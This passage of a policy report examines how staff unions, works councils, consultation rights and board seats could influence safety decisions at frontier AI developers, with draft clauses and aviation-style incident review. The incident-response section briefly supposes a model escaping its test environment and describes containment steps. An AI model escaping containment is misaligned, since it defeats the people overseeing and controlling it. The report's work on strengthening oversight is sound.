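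Defining which work the right covers would be harder. An engineer who improves Gemini's ability to recognise objects in video helps hospitals and film studios as well as armies. The developer who spoke to The National worried that Israel could use such models to analyse drone footage. Most of the people who build Gemini would never get to use a right that covered only tasks for a named military customer, but Google would never agree to one that covered any work that might help an army, because almost all staff could then refuse almost any task. A workable clause might cover adapting a model for a military customer, testing it for them and helping them install it.

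The unions could get an ethics body only if Google agreed to create one. A recognised union can demand information it needs for bargaining, and the CAC handles disputes about this, but the right covers only the subjects on which the union bargains. It would help the union obtain salary data, but not the terms of the Pentagon contract. Google has a poor record with ethics bodies. It dissolved an outside council in 2019, and DeepMind's own ethics board reportedly met once. The unions would do well to settle who appoints the members of any new body, and which documents those members can see, before accepting it.

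The demands about weapons and military customers are the least likely to succeed. Even restoring Google's pledge might change little. According to Engadget, staff want Google to rule out technology "whose primary purpose is to cause harm or injury to people", but Gemini is a general-purpose model, and Google could say that harm is not its primary purpose. The Pentagon contract reportedly excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over what the government does with the model. To stop a particular use, staff would need a promise about customers and contract terms, which Google has far more reason to resist than a general pledge.

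The unions have some leverage outside the law because DeepMind worries about losing its researchers. As in America, a union could also give up some pay in exchange for a concession such as a right to refuse, or embarrass Google in public. According to Semafor, recognition could cause a "PR headache" but might also lead Google to slow its investment in Britain. In that case, the union could win concessions for a shrinking office.

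None of the four demands deals with safety tests or model releases, although the organisers' email to colleagues was broader. Compulsory bargaining might help a test team more than it helps opponents of military work. A union could insist on negotiating a limit on consecutive nights of work before a launch, because compulsory bargaining covers hours. If the CAC imposes the bargaining procedure, the company must also consult the union about training, and the union could ask for every new engineer to learn how to report a skipped test. Recognised unions can also appoint workplace safety representatives, but their role is to protect the health of staff rather than the public.

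British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless the two sides state otherwise in writing. A right to refuse work is therefore safest in each employee's own contract, where the employee can enforce it even if the union later loses recognition.

Google can still offer the unions a wider deal to end the CAC case. Until the ten-day notice period that precedes a ballot expires, the two sides can agree to stop the procedure. Google could offer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and add a right to refuse narrowly defined military tasks, which the CAC can't order. The unions would have to weigh that offer against the risk of losing the ballot and waiting three years to try again.

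## Works councils, consultation rights and board seats

The unions at DeepMind need majority support before Google has to bargain, but several European laws let staff seek consultation rights with far less. Three employees can start a works council election in Germany, and in Britain 2 percent of the workforce can ask for a system of consultation. The resulting bodies have real power over AI that a company uses on its own staff, but very little over AI that it sells to the public. At a frontier developer, the same model often falls into both categories, because engineers use it before customers do.

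### Germany

Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001) lets staff elect a works council at any establishment with at least five permanent employees. Three employees, or a union with members there, call a meeting where those attending choose an electoral board to run a secret ballot. If the meeting fails, a labour court can appoint the board. Senior executives can't vote or stand. The Federal Ministry of Justice's official English translation includes changes only up to September 2022, so anyone relying on it should check the current German text.

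The employer needs the council's consent on the matters listed in section 87. These include temporary overtime, rules on staff conduct, and technical devices that monitor employees. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints half of the committee's members, and a neutral chair breaks ties.

A works council can have a say over part of a safety framework if the framework sets rules for staff conduct. In 2008 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that the works council at Honeywell, an American manufacturer, had a say over the procedure staff had to follow to report violations of an ethics code, but not over the whole code. A developer that requires its German staff to report incidents in a set way would therefore probably need the council's consent for the procedure, but it wouldn't need consent for the score at which a model counts as dangerous.

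The monitoring rule could work against safety, because it lets the council delay the logging that protects model weights from theft. A sensible compromise would let the company use the logs in security investigations but never in performance reviews.

On other matters the council has only a right to consultation. Section 90 requires the employer to discuss planned working procedures, including the use of AI, with the council early enough for objections to affect the plan. The council can bring in an outside expert under section 80(3). It normally has to show that it needs one, but not when it is assessing AI. It must still agree the details, such as the fee, with the employer.

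Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) also describes a right under Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act, which requires employers to inform the works council before putting a high-risk AI system into use at work. The EU has postponed its rules for such systems to December 2027, and in any case the article concerns AI that affects the employer's own workers.

Section 106 is the provision that comes closest to covering a model release. It requires a company with more than 100 permanent employees to have a finance committee, which the works council appoints. Management must inform and consult the committee every month on subjects such as production, marketing and investment. A release could well be one of these subjects, but the company may withhold documents if sharing them would put trade secrets at risk. A research lab might also claim the exemption in section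 118 for establishments that mainly pursue scientific aims.

Germany's Works Constitution Act would have helped in a case like OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. Under section 102, an employer must tell the works council its reasons before every dismissal; otherwise the dismissal is void. The council usually can't prevent the dismissal, but it would have had a record of OpenAI's reasons before the researchers lost their jobs.

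### France

French companies must have a social and economic committee (CSE), elected by staff, once they have had at least 11 employees for 12 consecutive months, according to Business France's *The Social and Economic Committee (CSE)*. The committee's main consultation rights, set out in Article L.2312-8 of the Labour Code, begin at 50 employees. They cover the organisation, management and general running of the company, and specifically new technologies that change working conditions.

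French courts have applied the rule on new technologies strictly. One judge suspended an AI tool until the employer had consulted its works council (CSE). CMS's *L'IA suspendue* calls this the first ruling to classify an AI tool expressly as a new technology under the article. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre applied the duty to consult to a pilot project, according to UGGC Avocats' *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*. In another case, the judge required consultation although nobody yet knew how the tool would affect staff. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* calls that reasoning legally debatable.

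The case of Infopro Digital, a trade magazine publisher, shows how much delay a French works council (CSE) can cause. In 2025, a court in Créteil made the company suspend its generative AI tools and open consultations. According to *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025), by the journalists' union SNJ-CGT, experts then worked for two months, and the CSEs at two subsidiaries gave negative opinions nearly five months after the ruling. A negative opinion doesn't bind the employer, so the staff's main power was to gain time for an outside investigation.

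Article L.2315-94 lets the CSE commission an expert investigation when the company introduces new technology or plans a major change to working conditions. The employer normally pays 80 percent of the cost and the committee 20 percent. A developer that gives its Paris engineers an unreleased model for writing code should expect such a request. The expert would study the model's effect on the engineers' work, and could reasonably ask how often it ignores instructions, since the engineers have to supervise it.

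Employers sometimes try to avoid consultation by calling a new tool an experiment. At Amplitude Studios, a French games company, management informed but didn't consult the works council (CSE) about a pilot of a coding assistant with about ten people. At the same meeting, the CSE learned that the company was already building an internal tool with Claude Code, according to STJV (2026), a games workers' union that is suing over the dispute. Despax (2026) recommends in *Consultation du CSE sur l'IA* that CSEs also cite a tool's environmental effects, which every mandatory consultation must cover.

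All these cases concern tools that companies used internally. For a public release, a CSE would have to rely on the broader wording on the general running of the company, or on the yearly consultation that covers research policy. A release that changes the company's whole business might qualify, but a routine update probably wouldn't.

French law also has an alert procedure that fits the failed weapons test well. Under Article L.4133-2, a CSE member who sees a serious risk to public health or the environment must alert the employer, who has to examine the matter with her. If they disagree, or the employer does nothing within a month, she can go to the prefect, the state's local representative. The procedure was designed for factories and chemicals, and a court might not accept that it covers a language model. A month is also too long to wait if the launch is ten days away.

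### The United Kingdom

Britain's Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004 apply to organisations with at least 50 employees. A request for information and consultation arrangements needs the support of 2 percent of the workforce, with a minimum of 15 people and a maximum of 2,500. If a single company employed all 1,200 people in DeepMind's London office, 24 of them would be enough. They can send their names to the Central Arbitration Committee, which tells the employer how many people signed but not who they are.

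The employer must then negotiate an agreement with elected or appointed representatives. The two sides can include any subject they like, so an agreement could cover safety frameworks. If the talks fail, regulation 20 sets the default subjects:

- Management must provide information on the probable development of the organisation's activities. This could include a major release, but it carries no right to a discussion.
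- It must consult on threats to jobs.
- It must consult, with a view to reaching agreement, on decisions likely to change work organisation or contracts substantially.

An employer that ignores these duties risks a penalty of up to £75,000. The CAC can order the employer to comply but can't suspend a decision the employer has already made. A French court's power to stop a tool until consultation has finished is much more useful to staff. Still, 24 people could use the British rules to obtain regular meetings while a union was still recruiting members, or after it lost a ballot.

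### European works councils after the 2025 revision

A release decided at headquarters affects offices in many countries, so a body covering all of them seems a natural place to discuss it. Companies can have a European works council if they have at least 1,000 employees in the EU or the wider European Economic Area, including at least 150 in each of two countries, according to Global Workplace Insider's *Revision of the European Works Council Directive* (2025). Management must start negotiations to set one up if at least 100 employees from two or more countries, or their representatives, request it.

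The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* (2025) strengthens these councils, but most of its rules apply only from 2 January 2029. Management will have to give a reasoned written reply to the council's opinion before it takes the decision, provided the opinion arrived within a reasonable time. If management withholds information because disclosure would seriously harm the company, it will have to explain why.

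The revision doesn't turn the council into a safety body. Its remit covers transnational matters, which the directive's introduction limits to measures that could affect employees substantially, excluding ordinary operational decisions. If management and employee representatives can't agree on their own rules, management must inform the council about production and sales and consult it on subjects such as new working methods and job cuts. A model release fits the subjects that require information better than those that require consultation.

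The table shows how far each body's legal rights reach. No court appears to have ruled on anything very close to these safety decisions, except in cases about the German finance committee and reporting procedures.

| Body | Safety framework | Release | Incident | Deciding provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German works council | Consent to reporting rules for staff, but not to test thresholds | Discussion in the finance committee, if the German company is involved | Consent to overtime and to monitoring of staff | Works Constitution Act, sections 87 and 106 |
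| French CSE | Consultation if it changes how staff work | Arguable for a major release | Possibly a public health alert | Labour Code, Articles L.2312-8 and L.4133-2 |
| UK consultation body | Consultation if it substantially changes the organisation of work | Information at most | Consultation if jobs are at risk | 2004 Regulations, regulation 20 |
| European works council | Consultation if it changes working methods across borders | Information at most | A special meeting if it seriously affects employees' interests | Directive 2009/38/EC as revised, Article 1(4) and Annex I |

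### Employee seats on boards

A seat on the board gives staff access to business decisions that consultation law mostly does not cover. In Germany, employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees, under section 1 of the One-Third Participation Act. Under section 1 of the Codetermination Act, the share rises to half in companies with more than 2,000 employees, but shareholders can choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie.

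German supervisory boards can require management to get their approval for certain transactions. A board could apply this requirement to the release of a model that had failed a safety test, though employee directors would need votes from the shareholders' side to do so. The staffing thresholds for employee board seats generally count only staff in Germany, and the seats are on the board of the German company. An American developer with 600 employees in Munich might have to give them a third of the seats on a local board that never considers release decisions.

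French law requires public limited companies to have employee directors if they and their subsidiaries have at least 1,000 permanent employees in France or 5,000 worldwide. Two employee directors on a board with ten other directors hold 17 percent of the seats, according to *Démocratiser la gouvernance des entreprises*. Research on such seats has found small economic effects and barely addresses safety.

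The rule doesn't cover simplified joint-stock companies, a form that many French start-ups choose. Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, started as one. As a partial substitute, Article L.2312-72 lets delegates from the CSE attend board meetings and speak, but not vote. In a simplified company, the articles of association must name the body where the delegates exercise these rights. An assessor should read that clause, because a delegate who sees the board papers may learn about a failed test before the launch.

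Neither Britain nor the United States requires companies to give employees board seats. Staff at Alphabet or Anthropic could get a seat only if the people who control the board agreed.

### Staff bodies at Mistral, Google and other developers

Mistral has long been large enough to need a CSE. Mistral AI's job advert *Labour Legal Counsel* is for a lawyer to advise on the "CSE and associated employee representative bodies". This suggests that Mistral has a CSE or expects to deal with one, but no public record of an election there has turned up. A French company can also hold the required election and get no candidates. An outside assessor could ask Mistral for the election record and the committee's latest opinion on an AI tool.

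Google's European works council is much better documented. In March 2020, 153 employees from 11 European offices asked for one, and Google agreed to set it up (Leprince-Ringuet (2020), in *EU*). The two sides reached a final agreement three years later. Under European law, default rules apply if such talks have not produced an agreement after three years, so the deadline may have helped.

Google's European works council sits in Dublin and is not a union. Management must consult it on cross-border issues such as mergers and job cuts, according to The Irish News' *Google workers' new Europe-wide council to engage directly with management* (2023). The council's agreement includes staff in Switzerland and the UK, according to UNI Europa's *Google European Works Council*, although EU law no longer requires this for British employees. If the agreement covers Google DeepMind, council members there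 could ask about plans that threaten London jobs. They would have a weaker case for asking about the Pentagon contract, unless Google planned to reorganise their work because of it.

Microsoft's German subsidiary has had works councils for years. In 2014 they agreed with management on rules that let staff choose where to work, a typical subject for such councils. An assessor can't tell from the councils' existence whether they have ever discussed an AI model.

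OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices in several European cities. Their staff in Germany could elect a works council even in a very small office, and their French subsidiaries must hold a CSE election once they reach the threshold. Neither company has to publish the results. The simplest check is to ask each office when it last held an election, who was elected, and what management has consulted them about since.

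### Unions in South Korea and China

Naver and Kakao, two South Korean internet companies that build their own language models, have had independent unions since 2018. Both unions belong to an industrial union that also organises chemical, textile and food workers. In 2025 Naver's union fought the return of an executive who had resigned after an employee's suicide linked to bullying. Kakao's union opposed the spin-off of the web portal Daum.

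Both disputes concerned how the companies treated staff and what would happen to their jobs, not the safety of an AI model. The unions' agreements could contain clauses on AI that never reached the news, so the disputes are only weak evidence of the unions' priorities. But a developer's staff can have an independent union for years and use it mainly for purposes other than model safety.

Since March 2026, Korean law has also allowed labour disputes over business decisions that affect working conditions. A union could try to use this to challenge a launch schedule that exhausts the test team. A complaint that a model endangers the public would still need some connection to the staff's own work.

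In China, every lawful union belongs to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads. A new company union needs approval from the union body above it, and employers pay 2 percent of their payroll to the union system. A company union is therefore independent of neither the state nor the employer. If it supported the company's safety framework, outsiders couldn't tell whether the staff agreed.

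Chinese law requires some participation. An employer must discuss rules on matters such as hours, pay and workplace safety with staff or their congress, and then negotiate them with the union or staff representatives. Since July 2024, companies with at least 300 employees have also needed an employee representative on their board of directors, unless they already have one on a board of supervisors. A Chinese developer of that size may therefore have an elected employee on one of its boards, which most American developers lack. But staff usually elect this representative through a congress that the official union organises, and the representative has no independent body to turn to for support if the company ignores her.

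### A German office and a release decided in California

Suppose an American developer employs 300 people in Munich through a German subsidiary. Headquarters in California plans to release a new model in ten days, although it narrowly failed the weapons test. The Munich staff want the company to consult them first.

The Munich staff need a works council already in office, because organising an election would take longer than ten days. With 300 voters, the council would have nine members. The company might argue that the Munich office is too dependent on California to elect one. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* describes recent rulings against councils in delivery areas that had no management of their own and were run largely through an app. An office with a local managing director and personnel department has a much stronger case for electing a council.

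An engineer tells a council member about the test. German law bars council members from disclosing trade secrets that the employer has marked as confidential, so they can discuss the result among themselves but can't give it to a newspaper. The council asks the managing director for the test report and a meeting about the release. She replies that releases are decided in California and that she doesn't have the report.

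She is probably right that the council can't demand consultation on the release itself. The finance committee can ask about the release if it affects the German company's own production or sales, but it is less clear whether she must obtain documents from the parent company. The council also can't call a strike, because section 74 forbids industrial action between it and the employer. A European works council would add little, since the release doesn't substantially change anyone's job.

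The council has more power over how the release affects work in Munich. If the engineers there will be using the model, section 90 requires the company to consult the council, which can call in an AI expert. If the system records each engineer's prompts in a way that lets managers monitor them, the company needs the council's consent. Without it, a labour court could stop the company from using the system in Munich, even though the California office chose it.

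Then the managing director asks 20 people to work through the weekend to prepare the launch, which also needs the council's consent. The council could agree if the test team gets time to repeat the weapons test. German lawyers disagree about how far a council may attach conditions largely unrelated to the overtime, but this condition at least concerns the same team's workload. The company's simplest response is to move the weekend work to California.

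The model would probably still launch on schedule. The Munich staff might get a briefing, a delay in using the model at work and perhaps a second test. For future releases, the council could seek a voluntary works agreement that gives it test results at the same time as the safety committee. Such an agreement binds the German company, which can normally end it with three months' notice. The California company would have to sign a separate promise to supply the results.

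## Negotiating an agreement on safety policy

Staff negotiating through a German works council, an American union or talks at Google DeepMind all need wording that lets an outsider decide whether the company kept its promise. "Management will involve staff in safety decisions" is too vague, because one email the night before a launch might count as involvement.

American employers don't have to bargain over most of the clauses below, so staff would have to persuade them or offer something in return. Astral Codex Ten suggests arguing that executives struggle to make credible promises because nobody inside the company can enforce them. An executive who intends to keep a promise could therefore benefit from a staff body that would protest if she broke it.

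### Notice before the framework changes

Advance notice lets representatives hear about a weaker safety rule while they can still influence it. The hardest part of a notice clause to draft is the definition of which changes require notice. At the transport company Transdev, a contract required ten days' notice of bulletins or memos about new policies or procedures. The company created a new supervisor post without notice, and an arbitrator found no breach because a post is neither a policy nor a procedure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2025). A developer could similarly exempt a single model from its safety framework without changing the framework itself, so the clause should cover exemptions too.

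A trigger for notice can also be too broad. A union for Ontario hospital staff wanted notice of any "anticipated" use of AI, but an arbitration board called this too "onerous", according to Global News' *Ontario public-sector unions push province for workplace AI safeguards*. A draft that management sends to its safety committee is a better trigger, because it has a date.

Notice periods in existing contracts vary widely. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), an American union, represents testers at Microsoft's video game studio ZeniMax. Their contract, *Agreement Between ZeniMax Media Inc. (Quality Assurance) and Communications Workers of America* (2025), requires 14 days' notice of policy changes that affect jobs or working conditions, except in an emergency beyond the company's control. Its article on AI also requires notice but gives no number of days. The news site Politico must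 give 60 days' notice of AI tools that materially affect jobs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*. The casino company Caesars must give six months' notice of new technology, according to Bloomberg Law. Accenture and Alphabet Workers Union-CWA's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* covers people producing content for Google. Its management rights article lets Accenture "modify or rescind reasonable policies" and sets no notice period.

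Universities and hospitals have useful rules on what happens after notice. In 1966 the American Association of University Professors said that university boards should overrule the faculty on academic matters only in rare cases and "for compelling reasons which should be stated in detail". New York law gives nurses and other care staff at least half the seats on hospital staffing committees. If a committee can't agree, the chief executive decides but must explain the disagreement in writing. A developer could accept a duty to give written reasons far more easily than a duty to follow staff advice.

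Managers will probably object that consultation is too slow. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, observed talks between the American health company Kaiser Permanente and an alliance of unions representing about 62,000 of its staff. Managers raised speed more often than any other interest. Union representatives replied that the delays arose because Kaiser had bought tools before asking the people who would use them. The objection is weaker still for a safety framework, which a developer might change a few times a year. A 30-day wait does little harm unless the company wants to change a rule for a model it is about to launch, which is when staff most need the notice.

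### Access to test results

Representatives can use test results to check what the company claims about a model. If they get results only on request, they will miss tests they don't know about. The agreement can avoid this by requiring the company to send representatives the results automatically, at the same time as the safety committee gets them.

At Kaiser, union members repeatedly asked for an inventory of the AI tools in use. Managers replied that this might not be feasible, and Kochan and colleagues think decentralised purchasing was part of the reason. The final text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), has a task force share information about planned rollouts, but it expressly requires notice to the union only for new AI that monitors productivity or performance. A frontier developer would find it harder to claim that it can't produce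 a list, because its framework already sets out which tests it must run.

American workplace safety rules are a better precedent. When staff or their representatives ask for a copy of the injury log, the employer must provide it by the end of the next business day. A union can also get individual injury reports within seven days of asking, but only the part describing what happened. A developer could likewise send a table of tests, dates, model versions and scores within a day, and a fuller account of any failure within a week.

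The company will reasonably worry about leaks, because the questions in a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. But representatives don't need to see the questions or the model's design to notice that the final version has no result for the cyberattack test. If they doubt a score, they could choose an expert, cleared by the company, to read the full report on company premises.

### Staff and computing power for safety work

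A company can keep a promise of computing power for safety work while the promised amount becomes a smaller share of its total. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If a company makes a similar promise when it has 100,000 chips and has 500,000 two years later, the promised 20,000 chips are only 4 percent of the new total. A clause that commits computing power therefore has to define the total and count the chip-hours the team actually used. It also has to list eligible projects, or the company could count work that mainly keeps a chatbot polite to customers.

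Nurses at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York have enforced a comparable promise. Their contract sets minimum staffing levels, and a nurse who considers her assignment unsafe can fill in a protest form and still do the work. In spring 2023 an arbitrator heard a complaint about the newborn intensive care unit. According to National Nurses United, the hospital's finance department testified that it hadn't budgeted for the 50 full-time posts the hospital needed to meet the new ratios. The arbitrator ruled for the nurses a week after the last hearing. That summer, nurses in two other intensive care units won $220,000 and an order to hire more staff, according to NYSNA's *Mount Sinai Critical Care Nurses Win Safe Staffing Enforcement Award* (2023).

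The penalty for understaffing the newborn unit was flawed because it cost the hospital less than paying nurses to work the missing shifts. According to *Mt. Sinai Hospital To Pay Nurses $127K, Unsafe NICU Staffing Fine*, the arbitrator based it on average daily pay of $643 for each missing nurse, then took off 20 percent because the hospital had made financial efforts to improve staffing. The $127,000 total covers about 247 missing shifts. Early the next year, arbitrators ordered three hospitals in the Mount Sinai group to pay over $2 million, and one of the awards concerned an emergency department where an earlier award had addressed the same problem (NYSNA's *Sinai Slammed With More Than $2 Million in Penalties*).

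A developer would barely notice a fine of that kind. It could instead owe the missing resources plus a supplement, such as 125,000 chip-hours next quarter for every 100,000 it failed to provide this quarter. Test engineers could also copy the protest form. An engineer would record the planned and actual hours for a test and what she had to leave out, then hand in her report as usual.

The company can fairly object that nobody knows how much safety research is enough, since AI safety has no accepted ratio like the number of patients per nurse. A percentage is harder to defend than a minimum tied to particular tasks, such as enough staff and chips to run every test in the framework twice before a release.

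Even a clause that works may not last. When New York nurses settled new contracts in February 2026, their union said it had defeated attempts to weaken enforcement of safe staffing (AJMC, 2026).

### Refusing a project on moral grounds

DeepMind's staff are seeking a right to refuse work on a project. To draft it, they and the company need to agree on who judges an engineer's reasons for refusing and how closely she must be involved in the project to use the right.

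French press law addresses the first problem. Since 2016, nobody can force a journalist to act against a professional conviction formed in keeping with her employer's ethics charter, so any dispute starts from a text both sides already have. An AI developer could similarly let engineers refuse to prepare or sign anything they reasonably believe breaches its published safety framework. This would not help someone who objects to a military contract that the framework allows. To cover such cases, the agreement would have to list the customers or uses that staff may refuse to work on, and the company could accept a short written statement instead of questioning people about their beliefs.

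The second problem reached the UK Supreme Court in 2014. British law lets medical staff refuse to participate in abortions, and two senior midwives in Glasgow argued that this right extended to supervising colleagues who took part. The court ruled that it covered only hands-on involvement. A team lead who assigns engineers to a military project would be in much the same position, so an agreement meant to protect her should mention supervision.

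France also has an older conscience clause for journalists. If a newspaper's character changes so much that the change damages a journalist's honour or moral interests, she can resign and still collect severance pay, normally at least a month's salary for each year of service. A developer could make a similar offer to staff who leave because it has dropped a published safety pledge, for example by letting them keep the shares due to vest over the next 12 months. This would make pledges more expensive to abandon, but it would also pay some of the most cautious employees to leave.

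Managers may fear that they couldn't staff a project if people could refuse to work on it. Requiring ten working days' notice and a proper handover deals with most of this problem. If many people still refuse, the company can recruit for the project, as it would for any unpopular job.

### An outside body to settle disputes

All four clauses depend on someone who can decide whether the company has complied. At ZeniMax this is an arbitrator from an agreed list, whose decision binds both sides. The contract lets the union complain about breaches of company policies as well as breaches of the contract. For a union at an AI developer, this provision might be more useful than a contract article about AI, because a safety framework is a company policy. The union could try to take a complaint about a skipped safety test to an arbitrator, though the company would probably argue that the procedure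 covers only employment policies.

The ZeniMax article on AI commits the company to six principles, including that AI systems should be "reliable and safe". A Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2023) described the article as a way for workers to challenge how Microsoft deploys AI. But the principles concern AI in the workplace, so a tester probably couldn't use them to stop a product. The contract also forbids strikes while it is in force, so the union depends heavily on arbitration.

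Arbitration is often slow. Under the ZeniMax contract, a complaint goes through three levels of management, each with 15 working days to hold a meeting and another 15 to answer. The union can wait 90 working days, or about four months, before it can turn to an arbitrator, and the hearing may be months later. At Politico, journalists complained in August 2024 about two AI products, one of which had published unedited summaries of the Democratic convention. They won in November 2025, and management later agreed to shut down both products, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*. Fortune (2026) reports that the Washington Post journalist Karen Attiah waited about a year before an arbitrator ordered the paper to reinstate her with back pay.

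A ruling after 15 months can still shut down a news product or restore a job, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Disputes over releases need an arbitrator whom both sides appoint in advance and who can rule within days.

If the company objects that an outside arbitrator can't judge a frontier model, the agreement can limit her to deciding whether the company ran a test or sent a document. Arbitrators can also apply professional standards written into the contract. Politico's contract required AI used in newsgathering to meet the newsroom's ethical standards, and the arbitrator found that the two AI products in dispute fell short of human work in accuracy and accountability.

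### An illustrative clause on framework changes

The following clause is an illustration, and no frontier developer appears to have signed anything like it. Days are counted from the date of the notice.

1. **Notice.** The company will give the staff representatives 30 days' written notice before it changes a test, threshold, safeguard or decision-maker in its safety framework, or exempts a model from any of them.
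2. **Documents.** With the notice, it will send the old and new wording side by side, its reasons, the latest test results under both versions, a list of the models affected in the next six months, and any written objections from its safety committee.
3. **Opinion.** The representatives may send a written opinion by day 14.
4. **Reply.** The company will answer each point in writing by day 21.
5. **Urgent changes.** The company may strengthen a safeguard immediately. It may weaken one immediately only if waiting would probably cause serious harm and the chief executive signs the reasons. A launch date or a competitor's release is not enough. The representatives will receive the documents within 24 hours, and the change will lapse after 30 days unless the company has completed the normal procedure.
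6. **Arbitration.** The representatives may complain to the standing arbitrator by day 26, or within five days of receiving the documents on an urgent change. She will rule within ten days on whether the company followed this clause, but not on whether the change is wise. An ordinary change waits for her ruling, while an urgent one stays in force until she rules. If the company broke the clause, the old rule applies until it has corrected the breach.

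Suppose the company whose model scored 97 on the weapons test, one point below the required 98, gives notice on 1 March that it wants to lower the threshold to 97. On 15 March the representatives propose repeating the test and keeping the old threshold for unvetted customers. On 22 March the company accepts the second proposal but ignores the first, so the representatives complain on 24 March.

On 1 April the arbitrator finds that the company left one point unanswered. Two days later the company replies that it has repeated the test, again with a score of 97, and the new threshold takes effect for vetted customers. Without the complaint, the threshold would have taken effect three days earlier, on 31 March.

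A determined company can therefore still lower its threshold in about five weeks. But it can't do so in the last ten days before a launch, and it has to record its reasons.

### How agreements fail

If the company marks every document confidential, representatives may know about a failed test but be unable to tell the staff who elected them what they did about it. Under Britain's consultation regulations, representatives must not disclose information that the employer gives them in confidence, but they can ask the Central Arbitration Committee whether the restriction was reasonable. In the United States, the limits come mostly from employment contracts and whatever the union negotiates. An agreement should require a reason and an end date for each restriction. It should also let representatives report, in every case, that the company has proposed a change, whether it met its deadlines and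 what position they took. Signs of too much secrecy include confidentiality markings on nearly every document and reports to staff that contain little except meeting dates.

Secrecy is harder to handle during a share sale, because a bad test result could lower the price. In a Danish case, an employee-elected director of a financial company told the head of his union about a planned merger. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that he could pass on such information only if this was strictly necessary for his role. The agreement should therefore name the lawyers and experts whom representatives may consult, and apply the same trading limits to representatives as to executives. An assessor can compare the dates of documents with the dates of share sales. A gap in document deliveries before each sale suggests that the company is withholding results. A representative who sold shares after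 receiving a bad result but before it was published may have broken the law.

Representatives can also use delay as a veto they never negotiated, for example by asking for another document whenever a deadline approaches. Signs of this in the record would include requests made on the last possible day, repeated extensions, and complaints that the arbitrator rejected. Management can similarly abuse the exception for urgent changes. If a company calls five of its eight changes in a year urgent, staff no longer have a real right to notice.

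Management sometimes wins over the representatives. Klaus Volkert, who led Volkswagen's works council, received almost €2 million in secret bonuses, and a German court sentenced him to prison in 2008. Usually it happens more gradually, as a representative spends most of her week with executives, comes to see problems as they do and hopes for a promotion. Warning signs include opinions that repeat the company's wording, elections with only one candidate, and pay rises that colleagues in the same job didn't get. Fixed terms and a guaranteed return to their old jobs would make representatives less dependent on management's goodwill.

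A clause with no remedy is the easiest failure to spot. Under Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the university may use AI "in its sole discretion", and the union may raise concerns at a committee. Kaiser's task force has five members from each side, but it can only make recommendations. Kaiser's agreement sends disputes about AI monitoring to the unions' local contracts. Where a clause appears can matter as much as its wording. OFNHP (2026), one of the Kaiser unions, told its members that moving key terms into local contracts would strengthen enforcement because the union could file grievances over them. When a clause has no remedy, the same complaint appears in the minutes of one meeting after another, with no decision or deadline.

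## Staff representatives in incident response

A clause on changes to a safety framework can give representatives weeks to read and reply. When a model gets out of its test environment, the people on duty may have only minutes to act, and waiting for a committee could let the damage spread. Representatives can still be useful in an incident, because many of the important decisions come after the first few hours.

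### The stages of a response

1. Detection. A monitoring tool or an employee notices something odd, and whoever is on call decides how serious it is. A representative who receives the same alert may add little to the technical judgement, but she might know that another team saw something similar last month.
2. Containment. Responders stop the model, cut its network access and cancel stolen passwords. They can destroy evidence in the process, for example by rebuilding a server that holds the only logs. A representative can check that somebody copies the logs first. She shouldn't have to approve the shutdown.
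3. Investigation. The company works out what happened and why its safeguards failed. A representative can sit on the review, suggest people to interview and ask about decisions that managers would rather not discuss.
4. Disclosure. The company tells victims, authorities and the public. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A representative who thinks the report leaves out a cause can add a written dissent.
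5. Restart. Somebody decides that the work can safely resume. The right to consent is most valuable at this stage, because a paused test rarely endangers anyone, while the pressure to resume it can be strong.

No frontier developer appears to give elected staff these roles. Other industries have used versions of them for decades.

### Joint review of pilots' mistakes

Suppose an American airline pilot climbs 400 feet above her assigned altitude and nobody else notices. If her airline has an Aviation Safety Action Program, she can report the mistake, normally within 24 hours of finishing work that day. Three people then review the report: one from the airline, one from the pilots' union and one from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator. They can recommend retraining her or rewriting a confusing procedure.

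The programme is based on a written agreement between the three parties. Under the FAA's guidance, Advisory Circular 120-66, the committee should decide by consensus, meaning that each member can accept the decision even if she would have preferred another. If they can't agree, the FAA's member generally decides. Once the committee has accepted a report, the FAA doesn't fine the pilot or suspend her licence over it, and the airline normally agrees not to use the report to discipline her. This protection doesn't cover crimes, drug and alcohol use, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety. Since 2018 federal law has presumed that a report qualifies unless the committee finds otherwise.

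The programme mainly gives the FAA information it wouldn't otherwise have, since many reports describe mistakes that only the crew knew about. It is much harder to show that the programme prevents crashes, because airlines adopted many other safety measures in the same years. In 2009 the transport department's inspector general criticised the FAA for failing to analyse the reports nationally, and for vague guidance that left the programme open to abuse. The programme also depends on trust. At American Airlines, the pilots' programme lapsed in 2008 after the company and the union failed to agree on its protections against discipline, though they later revived it.

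After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, can admit the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union as parties to its investigation. These parties supply technical experts and can submit their own proposed findings, but the NTSB writes the report alone. It doesn't let lawyers or insurers represent a party. In 2014 it removed both the cargo airline UPS and its pilots' union from an investigation because they had commented publicly on the crash without permission.

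An AI developer could copy the three-member committee fairly easily, except for the regulator's seat. No American agency has a comparable role in reviewing mistakes at AI developers, so the company and its staff would have to choose an outsider whom both trust.

### Elected representatives who can stop work

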